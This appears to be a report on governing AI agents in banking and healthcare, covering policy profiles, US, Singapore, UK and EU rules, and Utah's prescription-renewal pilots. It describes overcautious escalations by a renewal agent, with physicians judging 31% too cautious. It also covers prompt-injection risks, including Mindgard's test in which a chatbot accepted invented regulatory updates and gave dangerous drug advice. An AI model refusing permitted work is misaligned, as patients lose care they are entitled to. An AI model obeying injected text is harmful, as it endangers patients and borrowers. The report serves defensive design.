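- **Reconstruction of the decision.** The case number alone is enough to recover the tools, policy, redaction and factors behind the outcome.

In the reference design, the software checks the record before it saves a decision. If any invariant fails, the software sends the case to a person instead of issuing a refusal that the lender could not later explain.

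Redaction also removes most of the places where an applicant could hide a prompt injection, but a crafted value can survive in a field the model needs. Guda and colleagues suggest comparing the factors behind each decision with the factors the policy calls for. This would catch an injection that makes the agent refuse someone for a reason outside the policy, but not a false income figure that leads to an approval the policy supports.

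Least privilege affects speed as well as security. If an outside service $j$ accepts $R_j$ calls an hour and each case needs $d_j$ of them, hourly throughput cannot exceed the smallest value of $R_j / d_j$ across all services. A credit bureau that accepts 600 calls an hour can support 200 cases an hour at three calls each. If an agent with more access than it needs makes six calls per case, the limit falls to 100 cases an hour.

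The outdated policy affected customers more clearly than the other failures that internal audit found. The compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but the agents kept applying it while the new document was awaiting sign-off. This raised a possible issue under the US ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. The system's own monitoring did not detect the problem because every step followed an approved policy.

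Guda and colleagues propose a small fix. When a newer version of the policy has arrived but nobody has approved it yet, the software should treat the old version as doubtful and send the affected cases to a person. This keeps the sign-off but lengthens the review queue each time the policy changes. Their account of the history is inconsistent, describing the sign-off step both as the source of the delay and as a remedy introduced after the failure.

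The other audit finding, that nobody could connect tool calls to cases, took a lot of work to fix. The team had to change every existing tool's interface to accept a case number, then retest each tool. A bank that includes the case number in its profile from the start can make accepting one a requirement for every tool it buys or builds.

The system excluded one in nine applicants, and no technical change solved the problem. A separate route for people who had lost their credentials would have cost more than the product could support. The 2026 amendments to Regulation B removed the test that allowed a neutral practice to count as discrimination because of its effects, although lenders may still face claims based on effects under state law. It is still unclear what a lender owes to people its system cannot process.

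### What US bank guidance covers

SR 26-2, the main US guidance on models in banking, is an obvious place to look for a duty to review an agent. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued it on April 17, 2026, and expect it to be most relevant to banks with over \$30 billion in assets.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes "effective challenge" as critical analysis by objective experts, who need the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. A security engineer who reports to the manager of the agent project may lack independence. An outside consultant whose report nobody has to act on lacks standing. The guidance does not require a separate department, because its standard for validation is rigour, not the validators' place in the organisation.

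Validation generally comes before an ordinary model's first use. But the guidance allows a bank with an urgent need to start earlier if it gives more attention to the model's limitations, for instance by restricting its use.

The guidance also sets no enforceable standards, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". According to a footnote, the agencies may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

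Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves their controls to each bank's risk management. The guidance also does not count deterministic, rule-based software, such as a policy engine, as a model unless a statistical, economic or financial theory underlies it. In a lending deployment, SR 26-2 could therefore cover the conventional credit score that the agent looks up, but not the agent or the software that controls it.

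People disagree about what the exclusion means. Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, and colleagues say that it gave banks more flexibility but left a gap in supervisory expectations. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that it reflects a judgement that the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework, and that banks still need governance. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools they can use. State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

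The agencies promised to follow the guidance with a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* describes a later OCC report in which the request was still planned. The request would gather views but not itself impose duties. A bank should check whether the agencies have issued it before treating the April text as their latest position.

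PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a June Reuters report that AI had become a topic in routine bank examinations. Regulators wanted to understand how banks used the technology and were not yet prescriptive, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that the umbrella group for state supervisors published questions, document requests and risk tiers in September that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

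By October, regulators' questions had become more pointed. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports, based on anonymous sources, that three top US regulators were asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology, whether they use agents in cyber defence, and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. These questions don't create rules. But a bank that can answer the last one only with its vendor's marketing material is in a weak position if something goes wrong and an examiner has to decide whether its practices were unsafe.

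### Singapore's SAFR

SAFR, the Monetary Authority of Singapore's July 2026 paper with industry partners, covers the control software itself in much more detail. The Authority's announcement, reproduced in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026), calls SAFR "an industry-developed framework".

SAFR puts a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia explain that a single structured record, the governance envelope, holds what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Four components work on it in turn:

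1. **Agent identity.** The software matches the proposed action to a registered agent. Nothing else happens until this succeeds.
2. **Controls repository.** This is the institution's own rulebook, and it supplies the rules that apply to the action.
3. **Disposition engine.** It compares the action with those rules and chooses one of four decisions: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe.
4. **Audit log.** It keeps every decision in a record that staff can add to but not alter unnoticed.

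For the payment-exceptions agent, reading the rejection message would be classed as "auto-execute", correcting the account number as "escalate", and releasing money as "deny". Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' engine uses "allow", "review" and "deny", none of which is equivalent to "observe". A bank that uses "observe" should state in its profile whether an observed action goes ahead, because an engineer and an auditor could easily assume different answers.

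The contents of the repository matter more than the four labels. Fintech News Singapore says SAFR's agents might initiate payments, submit trading orders and approve credit applications, among other tasks, and companies have already applied the framework to agents that carry out routine treasury payments within a mandate. The bank in Hsu and colleagues' example allows no autonomous movement of funds. These companies and the bank could run the same checkpoint with different rules in the repository, so outsiders learn little about what a bank's agents may do from its statement that it follows SAFR. Hsu and colleagues see their profile as supplying what is missing, a declaration of limits that outsiders can examine and that a system like SAFR enforces.

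Inspectors may use SAFR even though, as Baker McKenzie stress, it is not regulatory guidance. Charltons Quantum's *MAS and Industry Publish SAFR White Paper Setting Runtime Safeguards* notes that the Authority's earlier voluntary frameworks, beginning with its 2018 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, now shape its conversations with the firms it supervises. It advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about SAFR. The Authority's draft guidelines on AI risk management are still the better source for what the Authority expects of a Singapore bank.

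### European and UK supervisors

UK guidance on models does not have the gap found in the US guidance. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, has had model risk principles in force since May 2024, set out in supervisory statement SS1/23. They cover AI models, call for independent validation and make a named senior manager responsible. They apply to banks approved to use their own models to calculate capital. Because the principles are about models, a validator could follow them closely without checking whether the agent can bypass its enforcement point. The Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how firms treat customers, said in 2025 that it did not plan AI-specific rules and would rely on existing duties.

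Guda and colleagues cite a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under data protection law if a lender draws strongly on it. An agent that only supplies a score to a human loan officer may therefore be making the decision in law, and its policy profile should treat the score as more than a recommendation. EU banks must also meet DORA's requirements for their technology, and the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to credit scoring from December 2027.

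Supervisors' immediate concern seems to be how banks would recover from a failure. According to Anand and colleagues, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because the two central banks fear that AI could seriously disrupt financial markets sooner than they had expected. This account also relies on unnamed sources rather than a published standard.

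A policy profile can meet only part of that demand. It can specify who may stop the payment-exceptions agent and require a log of unfinished repairs that clerks can work from, but the bank has to supply enough clerks who still know how to make the repairs. If the agent handles 500 repairs a day and each takes a person ten minutes, a two-day outage leaves about 167 hours of work.

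## Policy profiles and supervision in healthcare

A healthcare profile needs to plan for refusals as carefully as for approvals, because holding up a prescription may leave a patient without medicine, while holding up a doubtful bank payment usually causes only a short delay. The profile also draws on several kinds of law. In the United States, privacy law governs what an agent may read, state licensing law governs what it may decide, and federal device law may apply to the software itself.

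### Six duties as checks and records

The main privacy law is HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act. Its Privacy Rule limits how hospitals, insurers and their suppliers use patient data, and its Security Rule requires them to protect electronic records.

| Duty | Check | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Access control (Security Rule) | The agent uses its own account, and this patient has an open request | The agent, the patient and the person it acts for |
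| Audit controls (Security Rule) | The log is accepting entries before the agent opens a file | Every read, as well as every change |
| Minimum necessary (Privacy Rule) | Each field the agent asks for is on the list for this task | The names of the fields, without their contents |
| Patient consent | The patient agreed to this use and has not withdrawn | The wording, the date and any withdrawal |
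| Prescribing authority (state law) | The law lets this agent or clinician authorise this drug for this patient | The clinician's name and licence, or the waiver that applies |
| Medical device law | The request falls within the use that the organisation's lawyers assessed | The assessment and the software version it covered |

In a hospital, reading a patient's file without justification can itself be a breach that nobody can undo, and the hospital may then have to notify the patient within 60 days. Hsu and colleagues, by contrast, rank reading among the safest classes of action because it leaves nothing to undo.

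The minimum-necessary rule has an exception for information that a provider requests or receives to treat a patient. The exception does not cover a hospital's internal use of its own records, where access should depend on each person's role. A prescription-renewal agent should therefore have access to the medicines list and certain test results, but not to therapy notes.

A single yes-or-no field can't record a patient's consent adequately. HIPAA generally lets providers use records for treatment without asking the patient, but stricter federal rules protect records from many addiction treatment programmes. A patient may also agree to the treatment but refuse to have an AI system handle it.

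Prescribing authority is the hardest condition to meet. Most state pharmacy and medical practice laws are based on the assumption that a licensed human issues each prescription, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. Under such laws, a profile can let an agent prepare a renewal but must send every renewal, however simple, to a clinician for "review".

The policy engine can't determine whether the agent is a medical device. Congress has excluded software for administrative tasks, such as scheduling and billing, from the definition. It also excluded some software that advises clinicians, provided that they can independently review the basis for its advice. An agent that sends a doctor's approved refill to a pharmacy is doing administrative work, but one that decides whether the patient should stay on the drug is making a clinical decision. The same code can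 shift from administrative to clinical work when the doctor stops reviewing its decisions, so removing a review step should be an invalidation trigger.

### Utah's pilot with Doctronic

Utah has allowed the company Doctronic to test an agent that renews prescriptions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 although it is titled a draft. The agent may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a drug or change a treatment plan. It is limited to a list of 192 drugs and may not renew controlled substances.

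The patient first proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The software then queries Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records, to check for a newer prescription. Next, the agent asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms and recent tests. The case goes to a physician if the information conflicts or if the patient or pharmacist requests it.

In return, the state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic or the clinicians named on the prescriptions. It also waived telehealth providers' duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Patients can still sue, and federal law still applies.

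The agreement reduces physician review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* instead describes review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, which would be a much stronger safeguard than reviewing 250 patients in total. A total of 250 patients across 192 drugs averages about 1.3 per drug, so the agent could leave phase 1 without a physician having checked any renewals for some of the riskier drugs.

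The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the agent, but sets no pass mark. Utah's later agreement with Legion, which covers psychiatric drugs, sets one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Legion could meet the first threshold with four disagreements, and its true disagreement rate could then plausibly be as high as 3.6%, using the same 95% bound as for clean test runs.

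Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of results. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they did not agree, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time, which is a lenient measure because it counts renewals that only one of them approved. Neither figure would meet the standard for Legion. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has since started an independent review.

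The agent did not recommend renewal in the other 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations too cautious. Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more. That would change the decision rule, so the earlier agreement rates would no longer apply to the system in use.

### Security findings and the medical board's objections

The security firm Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot, not the Utah tool. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that the chatbot accepted invented regulatory updates and then gave dangerous advice about drugs, including a controlled painkiller. Mindgard says Doctronic closed its support ticket twice without fixing the flaws. Doctronic replied that its programmes exclude controlled substances regardless of what appears in a conversation.

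If the exclusion works that way, it is a sound control, because a prompt injection can't rewrite a list outside the model. But it doesn't protect decisions about drugs on the list, which depend partly on what the patient says. The state's review, described in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users", which is little evidence about attackers. The agreement's cybersecurity clause calls for separate test systems and integrity checks, but not an outside security test.

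In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately and complained that the state had not consulted it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) answered that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill. This reply addresses the risk in phase 1 but not in the later phases, which worry many doctors. The American College of Physicians objects to any system that approves renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. By contrast, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, calls the pilot's safeguards meaningful.

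Part of the dispute is about what patient information the agent has. Surescripts shows what pharmacies dispensed, but a full medical record may also show failing kidneys, a pregnancy or a doctor's decision to stop the drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered requiring access to that record, but instead recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share it or have a free telehealth visit, and note the reason if they decline both. Requiring access would exclude many people, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

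The memorandum argues that doctors and pharmacists often renew prescriptions with no more information than this, but concedes that missing information matters most in long-term conditions, the kind the pilot treats. It also proposes deleting Doctronic's malpractice disclaimer and lifting a cap on damages of \$200 or six months' fees, whichever is greater.

*Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, July 2026) says that Utah lets a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor. The agreement permits this from phase 2, but Fierce Healthcare found that the pilot was still in phase 1 after seven months and that the state and the board had a joint working group. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 9, the state had pilots with Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health,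 had signed on. Doctronic's original 12-month term ended later that month, and the agreement allows one extension of up to a year.

### A profile for a renewal agent

The Utah memorandum proposes drug-specific rules that are a good starting point for a profile. It would remove flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from Doctronic's list. Patients on the blood thinner apixaban would answer questions about bleeding before every refill and see a physician at about day 90, then twice a year. For chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts, the memorandum proposes a basic metabolic panel, a blood test that covers salts and kidney function.

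These proposals are fairly precise, but two of their timing requirements are unclear. The panel must be on file "within 30 days of the first refill", which could mean before or after it. Apixaban requires "current" laboratory values, with no maximum age in days. In the example below, "within 30 days" means the 30 days before the refill, and "current" means within the past 180 days. The example illustrates the method, and a hospital's own clinicians would have to set the real values.

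```
AGENT     prescription renewal, version 1.0

PERMIT    same drug, same dose, at most 90 days of:
          amlodipine, apixaban, chlorthalidone
EXCLUDE   controlled drugs, injectables, antiarrhythmics,
          short steroid courses, new drugs, changed doses
MAY READ  prescriptions, fill dates, other medicines,
          allergies, pregnancy, the tests and visits below

REQUIRED
  all drugs       symptom questions answered
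  apixaban        at least 90 days on the drug; kidney test
                  and physician visit in the past 180 days
  chlorthalidone  metabolic panel in the 30 days before the
                  first refill; physician visit by day 90

DECISION (use the first line that applies)
  identity or consent not confirmed   -> DENY, offer a person
  drug excluded or not permitted      -> DENY, refer
  required fact missing or too old    -> REVIEW by clinician
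  records conflict, warning sign, or
    patient asks for a person         -> REVIEW by clinician
  none of the above                   -> ALLOW

DEADLINE  a clinician answers each referral or review
          before the patient's supply runs out
RECORD    facts and their sources, consent, rule version,
          decision, clinician, time the patient was told
```

The memorandum lists bleeding, planned surgery, and newly started aspirin or ibuprofen among the warning signs for apixaban. Suppose four patients ask for renewals on the same morning, and all have confirmed their identity, given consent, and answered the questions.

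| Patient | Drug | Supply left | Other facts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Amlodipine 5 mg | 6 days | Dose matches the pharmacy record, no new symptoms | Allow |
| B | Apixaban 5 mg, for two years | 10 days | Kidney test 60 days old, visit 100 days ago, started ibuprofen last week | Review |
| C | Chlorthalidone 25 mg, first refill | 2 days | Laboratory system does not answer | Review |
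| D | Flecainide 100 mg, for five years | 1 day | No new symptoms | Deny and refer |

Patient B meets every condition about tests and visits, but ibuprofen and apixaban together raise the risk of bleeding. The clinician may renew the apixaban and stop the ibuprofen, a change of treatment the agent has no authority to suggest. Patient C may well have had the blood test, so somebody has to call the laboratory within two days to check.

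Patient D's case shows why "deny" needs careful wording in a healthcare profile. Here it bars this agent from renewing flecainide but does not settle whether the patient should keep taking it. If the agent reports only a refusal, a patient with one day's supply may conclude that a doctor has stopped the drug.

### When refusing is the greater risk

Failing closed works for the archive agent because the bank can delete the file tomorrow. With medicines, delay can do harm. An account in Medical Economics (2026) points out that if the next free appointment is three weeks away, a patient whose blood-pressure medication has run out may miss doses, which makes a stroke or heart attack more likely. For Patient B, apixaban can cause serious bleeding, but stopping it suddenly can allow a clot to form.

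Let $q$ be the chance that a renewal with a missing fact would be unsafe, $H_r$ the harm from an unsafe renewal, and $H_d$ the harm from withholding a safe one. Refusing is better only if

$$q\,H_r > (1-q)\,H_d$$

If 2% of such renewals would be unsafe, refusing is justified only when an unsafe renewal does more than 49 times the harm of going without the medicine ($H_d$). For a payment, $H_d$ is usually close to zero, so refusing is almost always right. For medicines, the answer varies by drug, so a single default for the whole list would be a mistake.

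The Utah memorandum cites estimates that missed medication is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. A renewal agent could prevent only some of these deaths. Doctronic's co-founder attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, and that includes people who can't afford the drug.

A short supply can reduce both risks while someone finds the missing fact. Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval if the drug is non-controlled, the patient is taking it, and the pharmacy has it on file. They may supply 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. For Patients C and D, the agent should therefore alert the pharmacist as well as the clinician. The pharmacist makes the decision under existing authority, so the agent needs no new powers.

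The deadline in the profile works only if enough clinicians are available. At Doctronic's escalation rate of 28%, an agent that receives 500 requests a day would send 140 to clinicians. At six minutes each, that is 14 hours of work a day.

### Emergency access

Sometimes a clinician needs information that the normal rules would withhold. An unconscious patient can't consent, for instance, and the doctor on duty may have no existing link to the patient. HIPAA's Security Rule requires a procedure for getting necessary electronic records in an emergency. Hospitals often call this "breaking the glass". With an agent involved, it could work like this:

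1. A clinician declares the emergency, signs in again and gives a reason. The agent can't do this itself, because a prompt injection in a referral letter could tell it that there is an emergency.
2. The control software opens one patient's record for a few hours and alerts the privacy office.
3. The agent may now read more, such as the full list of medicines and allergies. It still may not prescribe a controlled drug, because the override widens access without lifting the floors.
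4. The access ends automatically, and a clinician who needs longer has to ask again.
5. On the next working day, someone who was not involved reviews what happened.

The reviewer checks the stated reason against evidence from other systems, such as whether the patient was in the emergency department at that time and whether this clinician was treating them. The log should also show what the agent read, so the reviewer can judge whether the emergency required all of it. An unjustified override may be a breach that the hospital has to report. If most overrides are justified but the same reason keeps recurring, the profile is too strict and somebody should change the rule.

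Mavračić's sample card for remote clinics requires two people to approve an override, but a rural clinic may have only one clinician on duty at night. Requiring approval beforehand could block an override that the clinician needs, so reviewing overrides afterwards is the more practical safeguard there.

The emergency route also has to work when the policy engine is down, since that failure may be why staff need it. The hospital can keep a separate emergency account with its own local log, then merge that log with the main one when the system recovers.

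### What the policy check may see

A policy engine that checks every request could end up with a copy of every patient's history. The audit log would pose a greater privacy risk, because engineers design it so that nobody can delete entries. If an outside company runs the engine, HIPAA will usually treat that company as a business associate with its own legal duties.

Oswal (2026), in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*, describes a way to limit this by classifying each field of a request. The engine receives some fields unchanged, gets only an abstraction of others, and never sees the rest. For the renewal agent, the classification might be:

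| Information | What the policy engine receives |
|---|---|
| Drug, dose and days of supply | The values |
| Date of the last kidney test | "Within 180 days: yes" |
| Answers about bleeding | "Warning sign: no" |
| Name, address, label photograph and conversation | Nothing |

The log still needs to show what the agent requested. In Oswal's design, software on the customer's side computes a hash of the complete request before removing anything, and the log keeps only the hash. An auditor who obtains the original request from the hospital can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches the one in the log. The hospital can also reclassify a field later without invalidating old records.

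A hash alone doesn't hide values that are easy to guess. If a request contained only a patient number, one of 192 drugs and a common dose, someone with the log could hash every combination until one matched. Including a secret random value in each request would prevent this, though the hospital would have to keep that value for auditors.

Oswal's software drops any field that nobody has classified. This protects privacy, but a rule about that field then silently fails to match. If a profile forbids renewing a certain drug during pregnancy and nobody has classified the pregnancy field, the prohibition never applies. As with legal holds, the safe rule forbids the renewal unless the field is present and set to "no".

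Oswal reports that the first version of one abstraction preserved the identifier it was supposed to remove, so a reviewer should search the engine's whole input for known patient identifiers, under any field name. The engine also relies on whatever computed "within 180 days: yes", so the control software should derive that value from the laboratory record and not accept it from the model.

### Maiti's nine agents

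Guda and colleagues cite a healthcare counterpart to their own work in finance. Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company whose subsidiaries serve large hospital networks. They run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gives agents broad access to the machine they run on. Maiti groups the risks into six domains and links each to a part of the HIPAA Security Rule:

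| Risk | Security Rule provision | Main control in the design |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed credentials | Access control | A separate process holds the keys and makes calls for the agent |
| Misuse of the ability to run programs | Access control, access management | A sandbox between the agent and the operating system |
| Data sent to outsiders | Transmission security | A list of permitted destinations for each agent |
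| Prompt injection and false identities | Access control, security training | Sender details from the framework, and labels on untrusted text |
| Excessive database access | Audit controls | No specific limit on patient records |
| Machines configured differently | Periodic evaluation | An auditing agent that scans all nine |

The first three controls are enforced outside the model. Maiti calls the prompt-injection layer the most brittle of the four because it relies on the model to follow instructions about which text to trust.

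An audit on March 11, 2026 found four severe problems on three of the machines. One machine had 12 credentials in a start-up file, including keys for source code and the model service. Two had configuration files that other users could read, and a third exposed a model-service key. The company fixed all four problems the same day. Four medium-severity findings, about credentials scattered in working files, stayed open.

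The auditing agent found these ordinary mistakes without any new technique. Because the agent can log in to every machine, it is the most attractive target in the group. Maiti limits its permissions and stores its activity logs where the agent cannot change them, but acknowledges that the problem remains and suggests separating the software that scans from the software that repairs.

There is little evidence for the full design. The abstract says the company deployed it, but the paper later describes it as the "current migration target". The machines at the time had firewalls, some network logging and rules in the prompt, but not yet the sandbox, the credential process or the lists of destinations. The paper refers to a 90-day deployment, but its dated steps run from February 3 to March 11, about five weeks.

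Maiti also compares the design with 11 case studies from earlier tests of OpenClaw agents. Maiti claims coverage of all 11 in the abstract but nine in the conclusion. The paper's table lists eight as directly addressed and one as partly addressed. The other two are a problem with a model provider and an example of good behaviour. The comparison is theoretical, since Maiti reports no repeat of the attacks against the new controls.

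For a hospital, the most important gap is in the database row of Maiti's table. Maiti identifies unrestricted queries as a critical risk, yet none of the four layers limits which patients' records an agent may read. A list of allowed destinations doesn't fill the gap, because an agent that may post to Slack can post patient data there. The mapping also covers only the Security Rule, and the minimum-necessary duty is in the Privacy Rule. A hospital could use the table as a template for its security documents, but would need to add checks on which patients' records, and which fields in them, an agent may read.

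### Where the regulators stand

The main health regulators have not issued any rule on how a hospital should approve an agent's control software, but their existing positions determine much of what a profile must contain.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026 and relaxed its approach to some tools that give clinicians a single recommendation. The underlying exclusion still depends on a clinician who can review the advice, so an agent that renews prescriptions alone can't easily rely on it. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in Utah. That is weaker than clearance, and the agency could change its mind. The article also notes that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, and Utah has no power to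 waive federal law. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let an AI system count as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA had cleared it.

**The US Department of Health and Human Services** enforces HIPAA, whose existing Security Rule applies to agents even though it doesn't mention them. In January 2025, the department proposed a much more specific version that would require organisations to keep an inventory of their technology, encrypt patient data, use multi-factor authentication, scan for vulnerabilities every six months and run a penetration test every year. The department also wrote in the proposal that the risk analysis should include AI tools that handle patient data. These requirements are sensible for an agent in any case, but a profile should cite them as law only once the department has adopted a final rule and its compliance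 date has arrived.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, issued voluntary joint guidance in September 2025. They ask hospitals to set up AI governance, protect data, tell patients about AI where appropriate, assess bias, monitor quality, train staff and report safety events confidentially. They planned to follow the guidance with detailed playbooks and a certification scheme.

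**The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency** treats AI with a medical purpose as a medical device and tests difficult cases with developers in its AI Airlock programme. In September 2025, it set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare, with recommendations due in 2026. UK law separately reserves prescribing for listed professions such as doctors, dentists and qualified nurse or pharmacist prescribers. A UK profile for the renewal agent would therefore send Patient A's amlodipine request to a prescriber too.

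## Laws and standards that apply across sectors

Some laws and standards apply to AI agents in any sector, so a bank and a hospital may have to read the same texts. These texts differ in whether they are binding, who assesses compliance, and whether the assessment covers an organisation, a product or one deployment. Vendors often list them side by side in sales material despite these differences.

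| Instrument | Binding? | Who assesses compliance | What they assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses such as credit scoring | Yes, from December 2027 | Usually the provider itself | A product and its intended purpose |
| EU AI Act, AI in medical devices | Yes, from August 2028 | An outside body, for all but the lowest-risk devices | A product and its maker's quality system |
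| NIST's planned security controls for agents | Not for private organisations | The organisation or an assessor it chooses | An IT system |
| ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI | No | An accredited certification body | An organisation |
| OWASP's list of ten security risks for agents | No | Anyone who uses it | Whatever they apply it to |
| The Cloud Security Alliance's catalogue of AI controls | No | The organisation or an outside auditor | An organisation and its services |
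| AIUC-1, a certificate for agents | No | An accredited auditor and outside testers | A vendor's product |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | No | The organisation itself | How an organisation runs its agents |
| US government tests of frontier models | No, according to the executive order behind them | Federal agencies | A model |

A contract can make any of the voluntary instruments binding on its parties. Sector-specific guidance can be sorted the same way, and SR 26-2 and SAFR would both get a "no" in the second column.

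None of these instruments guarantees that a specific deployment will be assessed. A reviewer can apply OWASP's list or NIST's controls to a deployment but is not required to. The AI Act comes closest when a bank builds an agent for its own use, because the product and the deployment are then nearly the same.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures it uses to govern its AI. To get a certificate, a bank must decide which activities the system covers, assess the risks of its AI and the effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the bank may leave some out if it explains why in a statement of applicability.

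An outside certification body reads the documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. Because the auditors work from samples, they may never look at the payment-repair agent. The standard also doesn't require them to attack it.

If someone at a certified bank gives that agent write access to the supplier directory, the agent could get its own mistakes approved, but the bank's certificate would stay the same. The certificate also covers a second agent in the same department that still has read-only access, so nobody could use it to tell the safe agent from the unsafe one. A stricter standard would have the same problem as long as it certified organisations. Whether an agent is safe to run depends on its tools, credentials and rules, and these differ between agents and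 change from week to week.

The certificate is still useful evidence because a bank with a working management system is more likely to have a register of its agents, a named owner for each one and a procedure for changing access, which a reviewer can examine first. The reviewer should ask for the certificate's scope and the statement of applicability, since a bank could certify only the team that runs its customer chatbot. Good procedures can also produce bad results. In Guda and colleagues' deployment, the sign-off rule kept an outdated policy in force.

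### Which uses the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two ways an AI system can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The first applies when the system is a product covered by the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. Most medical devices that use AI qualify this way. The second applies when the system's use is listed in Annex III, which includes assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing their life or health insurance, deciding who qualifies for public healthcare services, and triaging emergency patients.

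| Agent | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs returned supplier payments | No | It does not evaluate people |
| Assesses mortgage applicants | Yes | Annex III covers credit checks |
| Assesses applicants for a premium credit card | No, under the draft guidelines | The card is not an essential service |
| Looks for card fraud | No | Annex III exempts fraud detection from the rule on credit checks |
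| Books hospital appointments | Usually not | The work is administrative |
| Ranks emergency patients by urgency | Yes | Annex III, and perhaps device law too |
| Decides whether a patient stays on a drug | Probably | It is likely to be a device that needs outside assessment |

The premium card is the least certain of these. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the draft limits the rule on credit checks to services people need to participate fully in society, such as bank accounts and mortgages. But the word "essential" appears in the Act's heading above the rule, not in the rule itself, so a card issuer that adopts this reading is relying on a draft. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission extended its consultation to July 23 and planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year.

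The Act exempts some systems that do only preparatory work. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives classifying documents and reorganising information as examples. An agent that sorts applicants' payslips into folders could qualify. The exemption does not apply to profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, so an agent that assesses the applicants is unlikely to qualify.

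Splitting a credit assessment among several agents, each with a harmless task, probably won't let a lender avoid the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* notes that the draft also covers agents that coordinate linked actions if those actions serve a high-risk purpose.

### When self-assessment is enough

For most Annex III uses, including credit and insurance, the provider checks its own documentation and quality management against the Act's requirements, then signs a declaration that the system complies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, states that outside assessment of Annex III systems currently applies only to biometrics. A bank that builds a mortgage agent for its own use is the provider, so it can lawfully approve the agent without an independent review, though authorities may inspect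 it later.

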